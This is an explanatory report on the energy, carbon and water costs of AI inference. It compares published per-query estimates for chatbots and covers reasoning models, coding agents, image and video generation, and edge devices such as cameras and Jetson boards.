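OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. He did not say whether the figure was measured or estimated, what method was used, how long the query was, or which energy uses were counted. It is therefore the least informative of the well-known figures, although it comes from the company with the most popular chatbot.

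Epoch AI, a research group, had published an outside estimate for GPT-4o four months earlier. It assumed that the model has 100 billion active parameters and that an answer is 500 tokens long. At two operations per parameter for each token, a query needs 500 × 2 × 100 billion, or 100 trillion, operations. An H100 at full speed would finish in 0.1 seconds. Epoch AI assumed that it reaches 10% of that speed, mainly because of the memory limits described earlier, so the query takes one second of GPU time. Each GPU accounts for up to 1,500 watts, including the server and the building, and Epoch AI assumed 70% of this, or 1,050 watts. Over one second, that is 1,050 joules, or 0.29 watt-hours.

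The 10% figure is the least certain of these assumptions. Epoch AI supported it with the market price of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model hosted by many competing companies. At full arithmetic speed, a million tokens would need about 22 cents of rented GPU time, but the average price was $3.50. If the hosts made no profit, their GPUs were running at about 6% of full speed, and any profit would mean a higher percentage. Epoch AI found that other reasonable assumptions could lower the result to 0.1 watt-hours or raise it to between 1 and 4 watt-hours.

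Jegham and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-4o uses 0.42 watt-hours for a 300-token answer, based on how fast customers receive tokens. That speed does not show how many other customers share the machine, so any estimate of this type depends on an assumption about batching.

Alex de Vries published the 3 watt-hour estimate in the journal *Joule* in 2023. The table below compares it with the other figures, several of which Oviedo and colleagues compiled. The last column gives the energy per output token where the number of tokens is known.

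| Source and model | Watt-hours per query | Output tokens | Joules per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues, Gemini Apps | 0.24 | undisclosed | – |
| Altman, ChatGPT | 0.34 | undisclosed | – |
| Oviedo and colleagues, open models above 200 billion parameters | 0.31 | 300 | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4o | 0.29 | 500 | 2.1 |
| Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0.42 | 300 | 5.0 |
| de Vries, ChatGPT in 2023 | 2.9 | 2,000 | 5.2 |
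| Chung and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B, GPUs only | 0.21 | 367 | 2.1 |
| Chung and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B, GPUs only | 0.04 | 361 | 0.4 |

### Why the figures differ

De Vries' estimate is higher than the later ones mostly because it assumes longer queries. De Vries relied on a calculation by SemiAnalysis that assumed 4,000 input and 2,000 output tokens per query. Epoch AI cites a large collection of real chatbot conversations in which the average answer had fewer than 300 tokens. Per output token, de Vries' figure is only 1.4 times Microsoft's, even though it assumes older A100 GPUs drawing their maximum power.

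Oviedo and colleagues also fault the 2023 estimate for leaving out batching. That seems unlikely to be a large part of the explanation, because a 175-billion-parameter model serving one user at a time would need far more than 5 joules per token. Reading its 350 gigabytes of weights for each token would take about 42 joules, at the 0.12 joules per gigabyte that Niu and colleagues fitted.

The AI Energy Score reports high figures because it tests models with one request at a time, without batching. Its average for Llama 3.1 70B at 16-bit precision is 1.72 watt-hours per query. With production-like batching at the same precision, Chung and colleagues measured a median of 0.04 watt-hours for the same model, and Caravaca and colleagues (2025) measured 0.08 watt-hours for 300-token answers. The AI Energy Score figure is roughly 20 to 40 times as high, though part of the gap may come from longer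 answers and from comparing an average with a median. The memory equation predicts a similarly high figure for a single user. Reading 140 gigabytes of weights takes around 17 joules per token, or 1.4 watt-hours over 300 tokens.

In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues measured about 4 watt-hours per query for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The figure is high because the research server they used had little traffic and did not batch requests. In *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, Adolf (2026) describes a common error in public debate, which is to measure one query on a half-idle server and multiply the result by a billion users. Oviedo and colleagues conclude that estimates based on such conditions, including two by the International Energy Agency, are 4 to 20 times too high for large services.

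Estimates also differ, by a smaller but more regular amount, because some count only the GPUs and others the whole site. At Google, total energy is about 1.7 times accelerator energy, so multiplying a GPU-only measurement by 1.7 gives a rough figure for the whole site. This raises Chung and colleagues' figure for Llama 3.1 405B from 0.21 to 0.36 watt-hours, close to Microsoft's estimate of 0.39, and their figure for the 70-billion-parameter model from 0.04 to 0.07. Oviedo and colleagues list the 0.04 measurement as the only production-scale result outside the middle half of their own estimates, which runs from 0.05 to 0.17, but the adjusted figure falls within that range. The ratio may be somewhat different elsewhere because Google's fleet uses its own TPUs as well as GPUs.

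The results also depend on hardware and number format. Microsoft's figures assume H100s and 8-bit numbers. Using 16-bit numbers would multiply energy use by about 1.7, based on the conversion factor that Oviedo and colleagues use.

A median is lower than a mean whenever a few queries use much more energy than the rest. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries would take 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours each. Dividing by 1.31 to remove the allowance for uneven demand, networking and spare nodes gives a mean of 0.56 watt-hours, 1.8 times the median of 0.31 watt-hours. This difference comes from ordinary variation, mostly in answer length, and excludes long reasoning queries, which the same paper estimates at about 4 watt-hours each. Altman called OpenAI's figure of 0.34 watt-hours an average, so comparing it directly with Google's median could make Google look more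 efficient than it is.

The close agreement between 0.24, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.34 watt-hours is partly luck, because the four figures cover different models and answer lengths, and for two of them the model and length are unknown. Measurements of open models with known answer lengths are better evidence that an ordinary answer from a large model uses a few tenths of a watt-hour.

### Water and carbon

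Carbon emissions per query depend heavily on where the electricity comes from and how the company accounts for it. Elsworth and colleagues report 0.03 grams of CO₂-equivalent for the median Gemini prompt, of which about 0.023 grams come from electricity and the rest mainly from making the hardware. They use market-based accounting, which credits Google for the clean electricity it buys, at 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. Location-based accounting uses the actual mix of the local grids, which for Google was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, and would raise the total to about 0.09 grams. *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026), from the Swedish low-carbon computing provider Berget AI, uses location-based figures and reports that a typical request to the open model Kimi K3 emits about 0.4 grams in Sweden and 3.2 in Texas on identical hardware. For water, Google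 reports 0.26 millilitres per prompt, based on 1.15 litres for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers. This covers only water that evaporates at the data centre, not the water that power stations use. OpenAI reports 0.3 millilitres, again without a method. Mistral AI's life-cycle study, *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, gives 1.14 grams of CO₂-equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer from Mistral Large 2, but no energy figure to compare with the others. Because a life-cycle study also counts stages outside the data centre, such as manufacturing, the 170-fold difference from Google's water figure does not show that Mistral's servers use 170 times as much water.

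### The dispute over disclosure

Critics accept that an ordinary query uses little energy but object to how companies chose and presented their numbers. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (September 2025) credits Google with measuring a production service. It also criticizes the company for not explaining what a median query is, publishing no totals, using market-based carbon accounting and counting only on-site water.

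The most serious criticism concerns the use of the median. Elsworth and colleagues explain that a small share of prompts, served by little-used models or with high token counts, consumes a disproportionate amount of energy. They chose the median because these extreme cases change a lot over time and would distort the estimate for a typical user. The median is reasonable for estimating the energy used by an ordinary prompt, but it is a poor basis for estimating the service's total consumption because it doesn't reflect how much energy the heaviest prompts use. Publishing total energy and the number of prompts would let readers calculate the mean.

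Google's choice of what to count is easier to defend. Its full method gives a number 2.4 times higher than the usual laboratory approach would have, and it covers more equipment than the academic benchmarks do. The largest omission is training. Epoch AI estimates that training a model like GPT-4o takes 20–25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 49 gigawatt-hours. If ChatGPT then handled a billion messages a day for nine months, training would add about 0.18 watt-hours to each, more than half the energy used to answer it. Companies can reply that this energy has already been used, however many more queries follow. It is legitimate to include training when averaging energy use over all queries, and to exclude it when measuring what one more query adds.

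Market-based accounting cuts Google's carbon figure to about a third of its location-based value. Google published both emission factors, so readers can convert between the two. They cannot make a similar adjustment to the energy figures, because neither Google nor OpenAI disclosed the number of tokens, the model or the hardware behind its figure.

Mistral's study was more open in some respects. The consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environmental agency ADEME collaborated on it, and two other consultancies reviewed it, according to the blogger Willison (2025) in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*. Willison (2026) still called it the best data available but regretted that it did not separate the energy of training from that of inference.

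*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that transparency has declined as models have grown, leaving users with almost no information about the resources the models consume. In September, Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported that no AI company had yet published how the energy use of its models compares. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026), from October, notes that companies selling access to closed models reveal little about their hardware, serving set-up or power. The annual environmental reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft issued in 2026 don't fill this gap. They show rising emissions and water use for each company as a whole, and Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) found that they differ in what they disclose.

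The companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, since rivals could use energy per token and a few public facts about the hardware to help work out a model's size or the cost of serving it. Epoch AI acknowledges the concern about trade secrets but argues that withholding data also hurts developers, because exaggerated figures circulate instead. Oviedo and colleagues similarly warn policymakers against alarming claims drawn from narrow benchmarks, and recommend that companies disclose ranges for different workloads instead of a figure for a single representative query. Such ranges would also address much of the critics' objection to the median.

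### Estimates for closed models in late 2026

The most ambitious attempt to estimate closed models' energy use without company disclosure is CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range). Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company founded by Luccioni and Gamazaychikov, released it on September 29, 2026. Its researchers ran more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 tests across different hardware and batch sizes. They then matched each closed model to open models with similar observed performance, chiefly speed, and used those models' measured power curves to estimate its energy per token.

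The results suggest that the energy used for the same task can vary more than 30-fold depending on the model. The most capable tiers, such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol, used nearly four times as much energy as lightweight ones such as Haiku and Terra. In about one in five comparisons between two models, the cheaper one had the higher estimated energy use. Newer models did not use less energy than older ones, which is compatible with large efficiency gains if developers use those gains to run bigger models. According to Saporiti (2026), in *Energia, quanto consuma l'intelligenza artificiale?*, Anthropic's models had the highest estimates, and the data did not yet include GPT-6 or Gemini 4 Argon.

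These are estimates, and speed is an ambiguous indicator of energy use because it also depends on batch size. A fast closed model might be a small model run in large batches or a large model run in small ones. Testing many configurations narrows the possibilities, but the result still depends on whether the provider runs its servers in a similar way. The differences between tiers of one company's models are probably more reliable than the ranking of companies, because a single company is more likely to use similar hardware and software throughout.

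No available tool lets outsiders directly measure the energy use of Google's TPUs, so Sustainable AI Group anchored its Gemini estimates to the accelerator energy that Google published in 2025. The estimates are therefore not an independent check on Google's figure.

Default settings also affect comparisons with the older figures. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes a PUE of 1.45, described as the US average, while Google reports 1.09 for its fleet. This difference alone makes the energy estimate about a third higher. The dashboard also assumes gas generation at 640 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, nearly seven times Google's market-based factor. Users can change both settings. The dashboard gives every model the same number of tokens, so it does not count the extra energy used by a model that writes longer answers. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap News that developers who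 consider the estimates wrong should prove it with actual data.

Open models allow more direct estimates of energy use, because anyone can run them on known hardware. Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, considered Kimi K3 on a server with eight of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. The GPUs are rated at 11.2 kilowatts in total, and the rest of the server adds about 1.5, for a load of 12.7 kilowatts. The H100 node in Microsoft's estimate has a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. The newer server also produces tokens faster, so its higher power does not necessarily mean more energy per query.

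Berget AI's carbon figures indicate roughly how much electricity a request to Kimi K3 uses in practice. If the 3.2 grams emitted per request in Texas come almost entirely from electricity, a request uses 5 watt-hours even at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, and a cleaner grid would imply more. That is over ten times the 2025 figures for ordinary chat. The model's size probably explains part of the difference, and longer requests from software that calls the model automatically may explain much of the rest.

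Mytton argues in *Energy use of AI inference* that energy per query is becoming a less useful measure. It worked for a chatbot that returned a short answer, but an agent can turn one request into a long series of model calls, searches and checks. Mytton proposes measuring energy per completed task instead, because that would include the retries and the reasoning that the user never sees.

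## How much more do reasoning, agents, images and video use?

A reasoning model uses roughly 10 to 25 times as much energy per answer as an ordinary chatbot. A coding task handed to an agent probably uses hundreds of times as much, though the evidence for agents is much weaker. Generating an image takes a few times the energy of a chat answer, and a few seconds of video takes tens to more than a thousand times as much.

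### Reasoning

A reasoning model generates intermediate steps before its final answer. The hardware has to generate every token of these steps, even if the user never sees them. *Where Should Agents Live* (2026) cites a comparison in which the model Phi-4 generated 378 tokens and its reasoning version generated 6,780 on the same task, about 18 times as many.

On a well-filled server, energy use rises faster than the number of tokens. Chung and colleagues measured this on one B200 GPU with Qwen 3 32B, a dense model that can run with reasoning on or off. They turned reasoning off for conversation and on for problem solving.

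| Qwen 3 32B, GPU energy only | Conversation | Problem solving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean output tokens | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Joules per token at a batch of 128 | 0.209 | 0.312 | 1.5 |
| Joules per token at the largest batch | 0.151 | 0.312 | 2.1 |
| Joules per answer | 95 | 2,192 | 23 |

Problem solving takes 11 times as many tokens. Each token also needs 1.5 times as much energy at the same batch size, because every step reads longer KV caches. The batch also shrinks from 512 requests to 128, which raises the energy per token by another factor of 1.4. Together, the three factors multiply energy use by about 23.

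The batch shrinks because the caches fill the GPU's memory. With 64 layers and 8 key-value heads, Qwen 3 32B stores about 0.26 megabytes per token, so a request halfway through a 7,000-token answer has a cache of about 0.9 gigabytes. The caches of 128 such requests take up almost 120 gigabytes and the weights another 65, which is roughly all of a B200's memory.

Across all the models that Chung and colleagues tested on B200s, problem solving used an average of 4,625 joules (1.3 watt-hours) per answer, and conversation used 184 joules (0.05 watt-hours). Problem solving used 25 times as much energy for 10 times as many tokens.

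Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 3.91 watt-hours per query for queries with a median of 5,000 output tokens, and the middle half of their results lies between 2.15 and 7.05 watt-hours. Their median is higher than Chung and colleagues' average because they assume very large models running on older H100s and count energy used by more than the GPUs. Their estimate for DeepSeek-R1 alone is 10.6 watt-hours.

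In the Microsoft estimate, answers about 17 times as long use 13 times as much energy, so energy rises slightly more slowly than the number of tokens. This conflicts with the measurements on Qwen 3 32B, likely because Oviedo and colleagues hold throughput constant beyond 4,000 output tokens, where the benchmarks behind the estimate stop. Growing caches would lower throughput, and they acknowledge that their assumption probably understates the energy of very long answers.

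Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, derived a formula for how energy grows with length:

energy per request = A × input tokens + B × (input tokens × output tokens + output tokens² / 2) + C × output tokens

A covers prefill, B covers the growing number of KV cache reads, and C covers the remaining work for each new token. All three depend on the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers. The formula fitted measurements of 13 dense models on H100s with an average error of 12%.

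Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues applied the formula to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Raising the average answer length from 2,048 to 8,145 tokens increased accuracy from 2% to 44%. It also increased the estimated energy from 131 to 1,363 joules, so four times as many tokens used ten times as much energy. The energy per correct answer fell from about 6,600 joules to 3,100. At 3,515 tokens it was lower still, about 2,100 joules, but the model solved only 15% of the problems.

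On a server that handles one request at a time, reasoning barely changes the energy used per token. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go*, ran Qwen3.8-27B this way on AIME problems. With reasoning on, it wrote 75% more tokens and used 76% more energy, at just under 30 joules per token in both modes. Reasoning could not shrink the batch, since there was only one request at a time, and reading the weights used most of the energy. But counting only the GPUs, each token took 17.5 joules, 56 times as much as in Chung and colleagues' test of the slightly larger Qwen 3 32B.

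### What happens during an agent session

An agent is software that lets a language model work through a task in steps, using tools such as a web search or a program that runs code. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* describes a session as a chain of requests, most of which cannot start until an earlier one has finished. A coding agent that has to fix a bug might proceed like this:

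1. The agent sends the model its instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request. The model replies with a short command, such as a search for a file.
2. The agent runs the command. Until the result arrives, the accelerator has no work to do for this session.
3. The agent adds the command and its result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which writes the next command.
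4. The loop continues, often for dozens or hundreds of calls, until the model reports that it has finished. Along the way, the agent may start subagents, which work on parts of the task in parallel and begin with a fresh context.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the first call contains 20,000 tokens and each of the next 49 adds 2,000. The last call contains 118,000 tokens, but the 50 calls together send 3.45 million, of which 97% repeats earlier text. With a stored KV cache, the server can skip the prefill for the repeated text, but it still has to read the cache.

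Real sessions look much the same. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of SemiAnalysis staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*, a program between the agent and Anthropic's servers recorded the timing and token counts of every request. Instead of the text, SemiAnalysis published codes that show where two requests begin the same way without revealing their contents. The benchmark fills the requests with synthetic text and sends them to the hardware under test, keeping the recorded pauses.

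The first version contains 393 sessions. The median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, a ratio of 320 to 1. SemiAnalysis calculates that a server with unlimited storage could reuse 99.2% of the input at the median, leaving only about 1,100 new tokens to process. Real servers have limited storage, and in one configuration that Quilici and colleagues tested, with 384 simultaneous sessions on B300 GPUs, about 92% of the input was cached. Recomputing 8% of the input instead of 0.8% requires about ten times as much prefill.

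These sessions are probably longer than most, because the staff of one technology research firm produced them and SemiAnalysis kept only those with at least 20 requests. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a competing benchmark, the mean input is about 27,000 tokens and the median output about 150. For GitHub Copilot's coding agent, Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite a median of 68,000 input tokens, 63,000 of them cached, and 247 output tokens.

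They used their formula to estimate the GPU energy of that Copilot request on the small model Llama 3.1 8B:

| Joules per request, 247 output tokens | 5,000 input tokens | 68,000, no reuse | 68,000, of which 63,000 reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 89 | 1,208 | 89 |
| Reading the KV cache | 43 | 574 | 574 |
| Other work per new token | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 138 | 1,788 | 669 |

Reuse removes 93% of the prefill energy, but the request still takes 4.8 times as much energy as one with a short context, because the model reads a long cache 247 times. The energy estimate for these reads may be somewhat high. Niu and colleagues' coefficients of 0.12 to 0.18 joules per gigabyte, from a newer GPU, would give about 260 to 400 joules.

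### Measurements of whole agent tasks

Luo and colleagues also measured complete coding tasks. Their agent attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. It used Qwen3.8-27B on a server with two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs and worked on one task at a time. Sensors recorded the power drawn by the GPUs, processors, memory and the whole server.

An average task took 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 watt-hours. At the server's average draw of 1,406 watts, that is about 35 minutes of work. The GPUs used 56% of the energy, so measuring them alone would have missed the other 44%. The CPUs used 24%, and most of the rest went to fans and conversion losses.

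The agent used 58.4 joules per output token, 63 times as much as the same server used for chat. The chat figure was 0.92 joules per token, with prompts arriving at 16 per second and about 20 in progress at once. Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of batching, the growing context and the pauses for tools.

Their AIME test separates these causes because it also ran one request at a time, but without tools and with shorter contexts. It used 29.8 joules per token, 32 times as much as batched chat. The agent used about twice as much as the AIME test, so its tools and longer contexts account for only a factor of about two in the 63-fold gap. The rest comes from serving a single user, which a provider with many customers can avoid.

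Tool pauses seem to explain little of that factor of two. The GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model was running and 150 while a tool was running, and their average of 785 watts suggests that the pauses took up little of the time. The growing context is a better explanation, because later turns in a session took longer and used more energy while the server's power draw hardly changed.

An agent uses up to 136.5 times as much electricity as a chatbot query, according to a figure much quoted in 2026. The figure comes from *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025), a study at the Korean university KAIST. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 70B on eight A100 GPUs and gave it questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agent, Reflexion, reviews its failed attempts and tries again. It used 348 watt-hours per question, while an ordinary chat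 prompt on the same machine used 2.55. Both measurements include only the GPUs' electricity and come from a server that handled one request at a time.

Reflexion's figure is for the setting with the highest accuracy, where extra effort achieves little. Early on, 9 more seconds of work raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points, but a later gain of the same size took 270 more seconds. Other agents did better with less energy:

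| Agent and model | Accuracy | Watt-hours per question |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 348 |
| LATS, Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 158 |
| Reflexion, Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 42 |
| LATS, Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 23 |

LATS explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and continues with the most promising. With the smaller model, it answered more questions correctly than Reflexion did with the larger one, using a fifteenth of the energy. The test had only 50 questions, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but the differences in energy are too large to be chance. The 136.5 figure is for an inefficient agent run at its limit.

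Kim and colleagues also found that the GPUs could be idle for up to 54.5% of a task, mostly while the agent waited for Wikipedia or other outside tools. A busy service can fill those gaps with other customers' requests. When the researchers ran many copies of ReAct, a simpler agent, at once, the server's output on HotpotQA rose from 0.10 to 2.6 questions per second, while the average question took about twice as long. While an agent waits, though, its session's cache either takes up GPU memory that other requests could use or has to be moved to slower memory and back.

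Kim and colleagues at KAIST extrapolated the result to 71.4 million people asking an agent one question a day, which would take about 1 gigawatt. They call this conservative because it counts only the GPUs and because commercial models are larger than 70 billion parameters. For the workload they tested, though, it is probably a large overestimate. Their baseline of 2.55 watt-hours is about 60 times what Chung and colleagues measured for the same model on H100s with large batches, whereas counting the whole site would add only about 70%.

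No provider has published energy measurements for a commercial agent. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates, gives 150 watt-hours for one task delegated to a coding agent, with a range of 60 to 290. This rests on a single analyst's usage logs and on assumed energy per token. The assumption about cached input matters most, as applying another analyst's factors from the database to the median AgentX request shows:

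- 444 output tokens at 1,950 watt-hours per million: 0.9 watt-hours
- about 1,100 new input tokens at 390 per million: 0.4 watt-hours
- about 140,900 cached tokens at 39 per million: 5.5 watt-hours

The total for one request is 6.8 watt-hours, and about 80% of it depends on an estimate that cached input takes a tenth of the energy of new input. Analysts have used values from 1% to 25%, which would put the total between 1.9 and 15 watt-hours.

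### Generating images and video

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it at a time until a picture matching the user's description remains. Each denoising step runs the whole network over the whole picture, so 50 steps take about twice as much energy as 25. The energy needed is nearly fixed once the user has chosen the number of steps and the size of the picture, whereas a language model's energy use depends on the length of its output.

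Chung and colleagues tested image models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters at their default settings of 20 to 50 steps. The energy per image varied 20-fold, and model size did not predict it well. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion. Chung and colleagues attribute this largely to Hunyuan-DiT's 50 steps, against 28 for the larger model. The step count cannot fully explain the difference, because multiplying parameters by steps still gives Hunyuan-DiT only a third of the larger model's total. Differences in the networks' design or software probably account for the rest.

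A video model denoises all the frames of a clip together, so that objects move smoothly from one frame to the next. It divides the clip into small patches, and the number of patches grows with resolution and frame count. Doubling the picture's width and height quadruples the number of patches. This can increase the arithmetic in the attention step up to 16-fold, because that step compares patches with one another.

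Generating one clip used between 7 and 322 watt-hours (26 kilojoules to 1.16 megajoules), counting only the GPUs. HunyuanVideo used the most, for 129 frames at a height of 720 pixels, or about five seconds at 24 frames per second. Each frame took 2.5 watt-hours, several times as much as a whole chat answer. HunyuanVideo used four times as much energy as Wan 2.1 14B, a model of similar size. CogVideoX 1.5, with only 5 billion parameters, also used more than Wan, largely because its frames have 2.6 times as many pixels.

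All of these models are open, and users can change the number of steps, the resolution and the clip length, so the figures apply only to the default settings.

### Images and video as input

Many chatbots accept pictures and video. An extra network called an encoder converts them into tokens, which the language model processes along with the text. In Chung and colleagues' tests of three Qwen 3 models, adding an image to the input multiplied the energy per output token by 1.1 to 5.2, and adding a video multiplied it by 1.3 to 15.

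The encoder's arithmetic is only part of the reason. Like long answers, the additional tokens take up cache memory, which can reduce the batch size. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the bottleneck was the server's CPUs, which had to decode each image or video and cut it into tiles. They could not do this fast enough to keep the GPU supplied, so the batch stayed small even though there was memory to spare. Upgrading only the GPU would have left more of its capacity unused.

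### The figures side by side

The table gives all figures in watt-hours, along with what each one counts. As before, multiplying GPU-only figures by Google's factor of about 1.7 roughly converts them to whole-site figures, but there is no such factor for tests that ran one request at a time. Bahi adjusts published estimates so that they all include the server and data-centre overhead but not idle machines. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from a single modelling study, and the figures for agents are based on how two people use them.

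| Unit of work | Watt-hours | Equipment counted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer, models above 200 billion parameters (Oviedo and colleagues) | 0.31 | Server and data-centre overhead | Estimate, full batches |
| Chat answer, Qwen 3 32B (Chung and colleagues) | 0.026 | GPU | Measured, full batches |
| Reasoning answer, Qwen 3 32B (Chung and colleagues) | 0.61 | GPU | Measured, full batches |
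| Reasoning answer, average of models (Chung and colleagues) | 1.3 | GPUs | Measured, full batches |
| Query with 5,000 output tokens, models above 200 billion parameters (Oviedo and colleagues) | 3.9 (2.2–7.1) | Server and data-centre overhead | Estimate, full batches |
| Reasoning answer (Bahi) | 4.7 (1.1–34) | Server and data-centre overhead | Median of published estimates |
| AIME problem with reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B (Luo and colleagues) | 87 | Whole server | Measured, one request at a time |
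| One Copilot-style request with reuse, Llama 3.1 8B (Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues) | 0.19 | GPU | Calculated from formula |
| HotpotQA question, agents on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (Kim and colleagues) | 23–348 | GPUs | Measured, one user request at a time |
| Coding task, Qwen3.8-27B (Luo and colleagues) | 830 | Whole server | Measured, one agent at a time |
| Task delegated to a coding agent (Bahi) | 150 (60–290) | Server and data-centre overhead | One analyst's logs |
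| A developer's day with coding agents (Bahi) | 2,150 (1,200–5,900) | Server and data-centre overhead | Two analysts' logs |
| One generated image (Bahi) | 1.2 (0.63–13) | Server and data-centre overhead | Median of three estimates |
| One short video (Chung and colleagues) | 7–322 | GPUs | Measured, open models |
| One short video (Bahi) | 124 (4.3–944) | Server and data-centre overhead | Median of three estimates |

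## What does inference cost in cameras, vehicles, phones and laptops?

A small computer beside a camera typically uses 0.1 to 0.5 joules to detect the objects in one video frame. A driverless taxi's computers and sensors draw about a kilowatt. A desktop computer running a 27-billion-parameter language model for one person uses up to 15 joules per token, which may be 60 times as much as a busy server uses for a model of similar size.

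Cameras, vehicles, phones and laptops run models under different conditions from a server. A battery or a small fan limits their power. A camera delivers a new frame about every 33 milliseconds, and a late result may be useless. One camera or one person usually supplies all the work, so the device cannot collect a large batch. The owner has often already paid for the hardware, which leaves electricity as the only running cost.

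### Early measurements of image networks

*An Analysis of Deep Neural Network Models for Practical Applications* (Canziani, Culurciello and Paszke, 2016) measured image-classification networks on a Jetson TX1, one of Nvidia's small computers for robots and cameras. The board drew 1.3 watts when idle, and every network added about 11.8 watts at full utilisation. Energy per image therefore depended almost entirely on processing time, which rose in proportion to the number of operations. VGG, the heaviest network, processed 5 images per second and used about 2.6 joules per image.

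Processing images one at a time instead of in batches slows a small board less than a large GPU. Bianco, Cadene and colleagues timed the DenseNet-121 network on both in *Benchmark Analysis of Representative Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2018). On a desktop GPU, the time per image fell from 8.9 milliseconds for a single image to 1.4 in a batch of 64. On the Jetson TX1, a small board, it fell only from 66 milliseconds to 38 in a batch of 32, the largest that fitted in memory. A small chip has fewer arithmetic units, so one image probably keeps most of them busy.

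In *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021) compared how many operations image classifiers released between 2012 and 2021 need per image. AlexNet, which started the deep-learning boom in 2012, needed 1.4 billion and classified 57% of test images correctly. The most accurate network of 2021 reached 90% with 1,040 billion operations. But by 2019, EfficientNet-B1 reached 79% with the same number of operations as AlexNet. To estimate energy per image, they divided each network's operations by the operations per joule that GPUs achieved in the year the network was released. The estimate grew exponentially for the most accurate networks, but the trend across all networks was almost flat.

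### Current detectors on current boards

Object detection is harder than classification because the model must also locate each object. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) ran YOLO26s, a recent network from the widely used YOLO family, on a Jetson Orin Nano Super to find fruit in images. With ordinary PyTorch and 32-bit numbers, the board processed about 27 images per second at 13 watts, or 0.48 joules per image. Compiling the network with Nvidia's TensorRT and using 16-bit numbers raised the speed to 67–75 images per second and cut the energy to 0.17 joules per image, with almost no loss of accuracy. Using 8-bit numbers saved another 12–14% of the energy but no time, and accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points.

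The network took 6 of the 13–15 milliseconds per image, and the rest went to preparing the picture and turning the output into bounding boxes. *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between the network and the full pipeline, measured in energy on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detector used 22 millijoules per frame when it ran alone, while the whole loop, in which a tiny second network reads the number on each sign, used 104 millijoules.

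Park and colleagues removed 60% of a small detector's parameters and half its arithmetic, but its running time fell by 7% at most. Canziani and colleagues found in 2016 that the number of operations in a network predicts its running time. That rule does not hold for a network this small, probably because fixed overheads take up much of the time.

| Task and board | Frames per second | Watts | Joules per frame |
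|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-sign reading, whole loop, AGX Orin | 94 | 9.8 | 0.10 |
| Fruit detection, 16-bit, Orin Nano Super | 67–75 | 12 | 0.17 |
| Fruit detection, tracking and counting in video, same board | 45–54 | 8.4–10.1 | 0.19 |
| Small drone detector (YOLO11n), Orin NX | 44 | 10 (limit) | 0.23 |
| Drone detector (LAF-YOLOv10), Orin Nano | 24 | 11.4 (peak) | 0.47 |
| Medium drone detector (YOLO11m), Orin NX | 30 | 40 (limit) | 1.36 |

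The drone figures are upper estimates. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026), the source of both YOLO11 rows, divides the board's power limit by the frame rate, but the board may draw less than that limit. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) gives peak rather than average power.

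The other rows come from boards running at full speed, without the idle time between a real camera's frames. The fruit-counting board draws 6.1 watts when idle, or 0.20 joules per frame at 30 frames per second. Each frame needs another 0.05 to 0.07 joules above idle, for a total of 0.25 to 0.28. The same calculation for the speed-sign reader also gives about 0.25 joules, two and a half times its figure in the table. At ordinary video rates, then, lowering the idle power would save more energy than shrinking the network, unless the smaller network can run on a smaller board.

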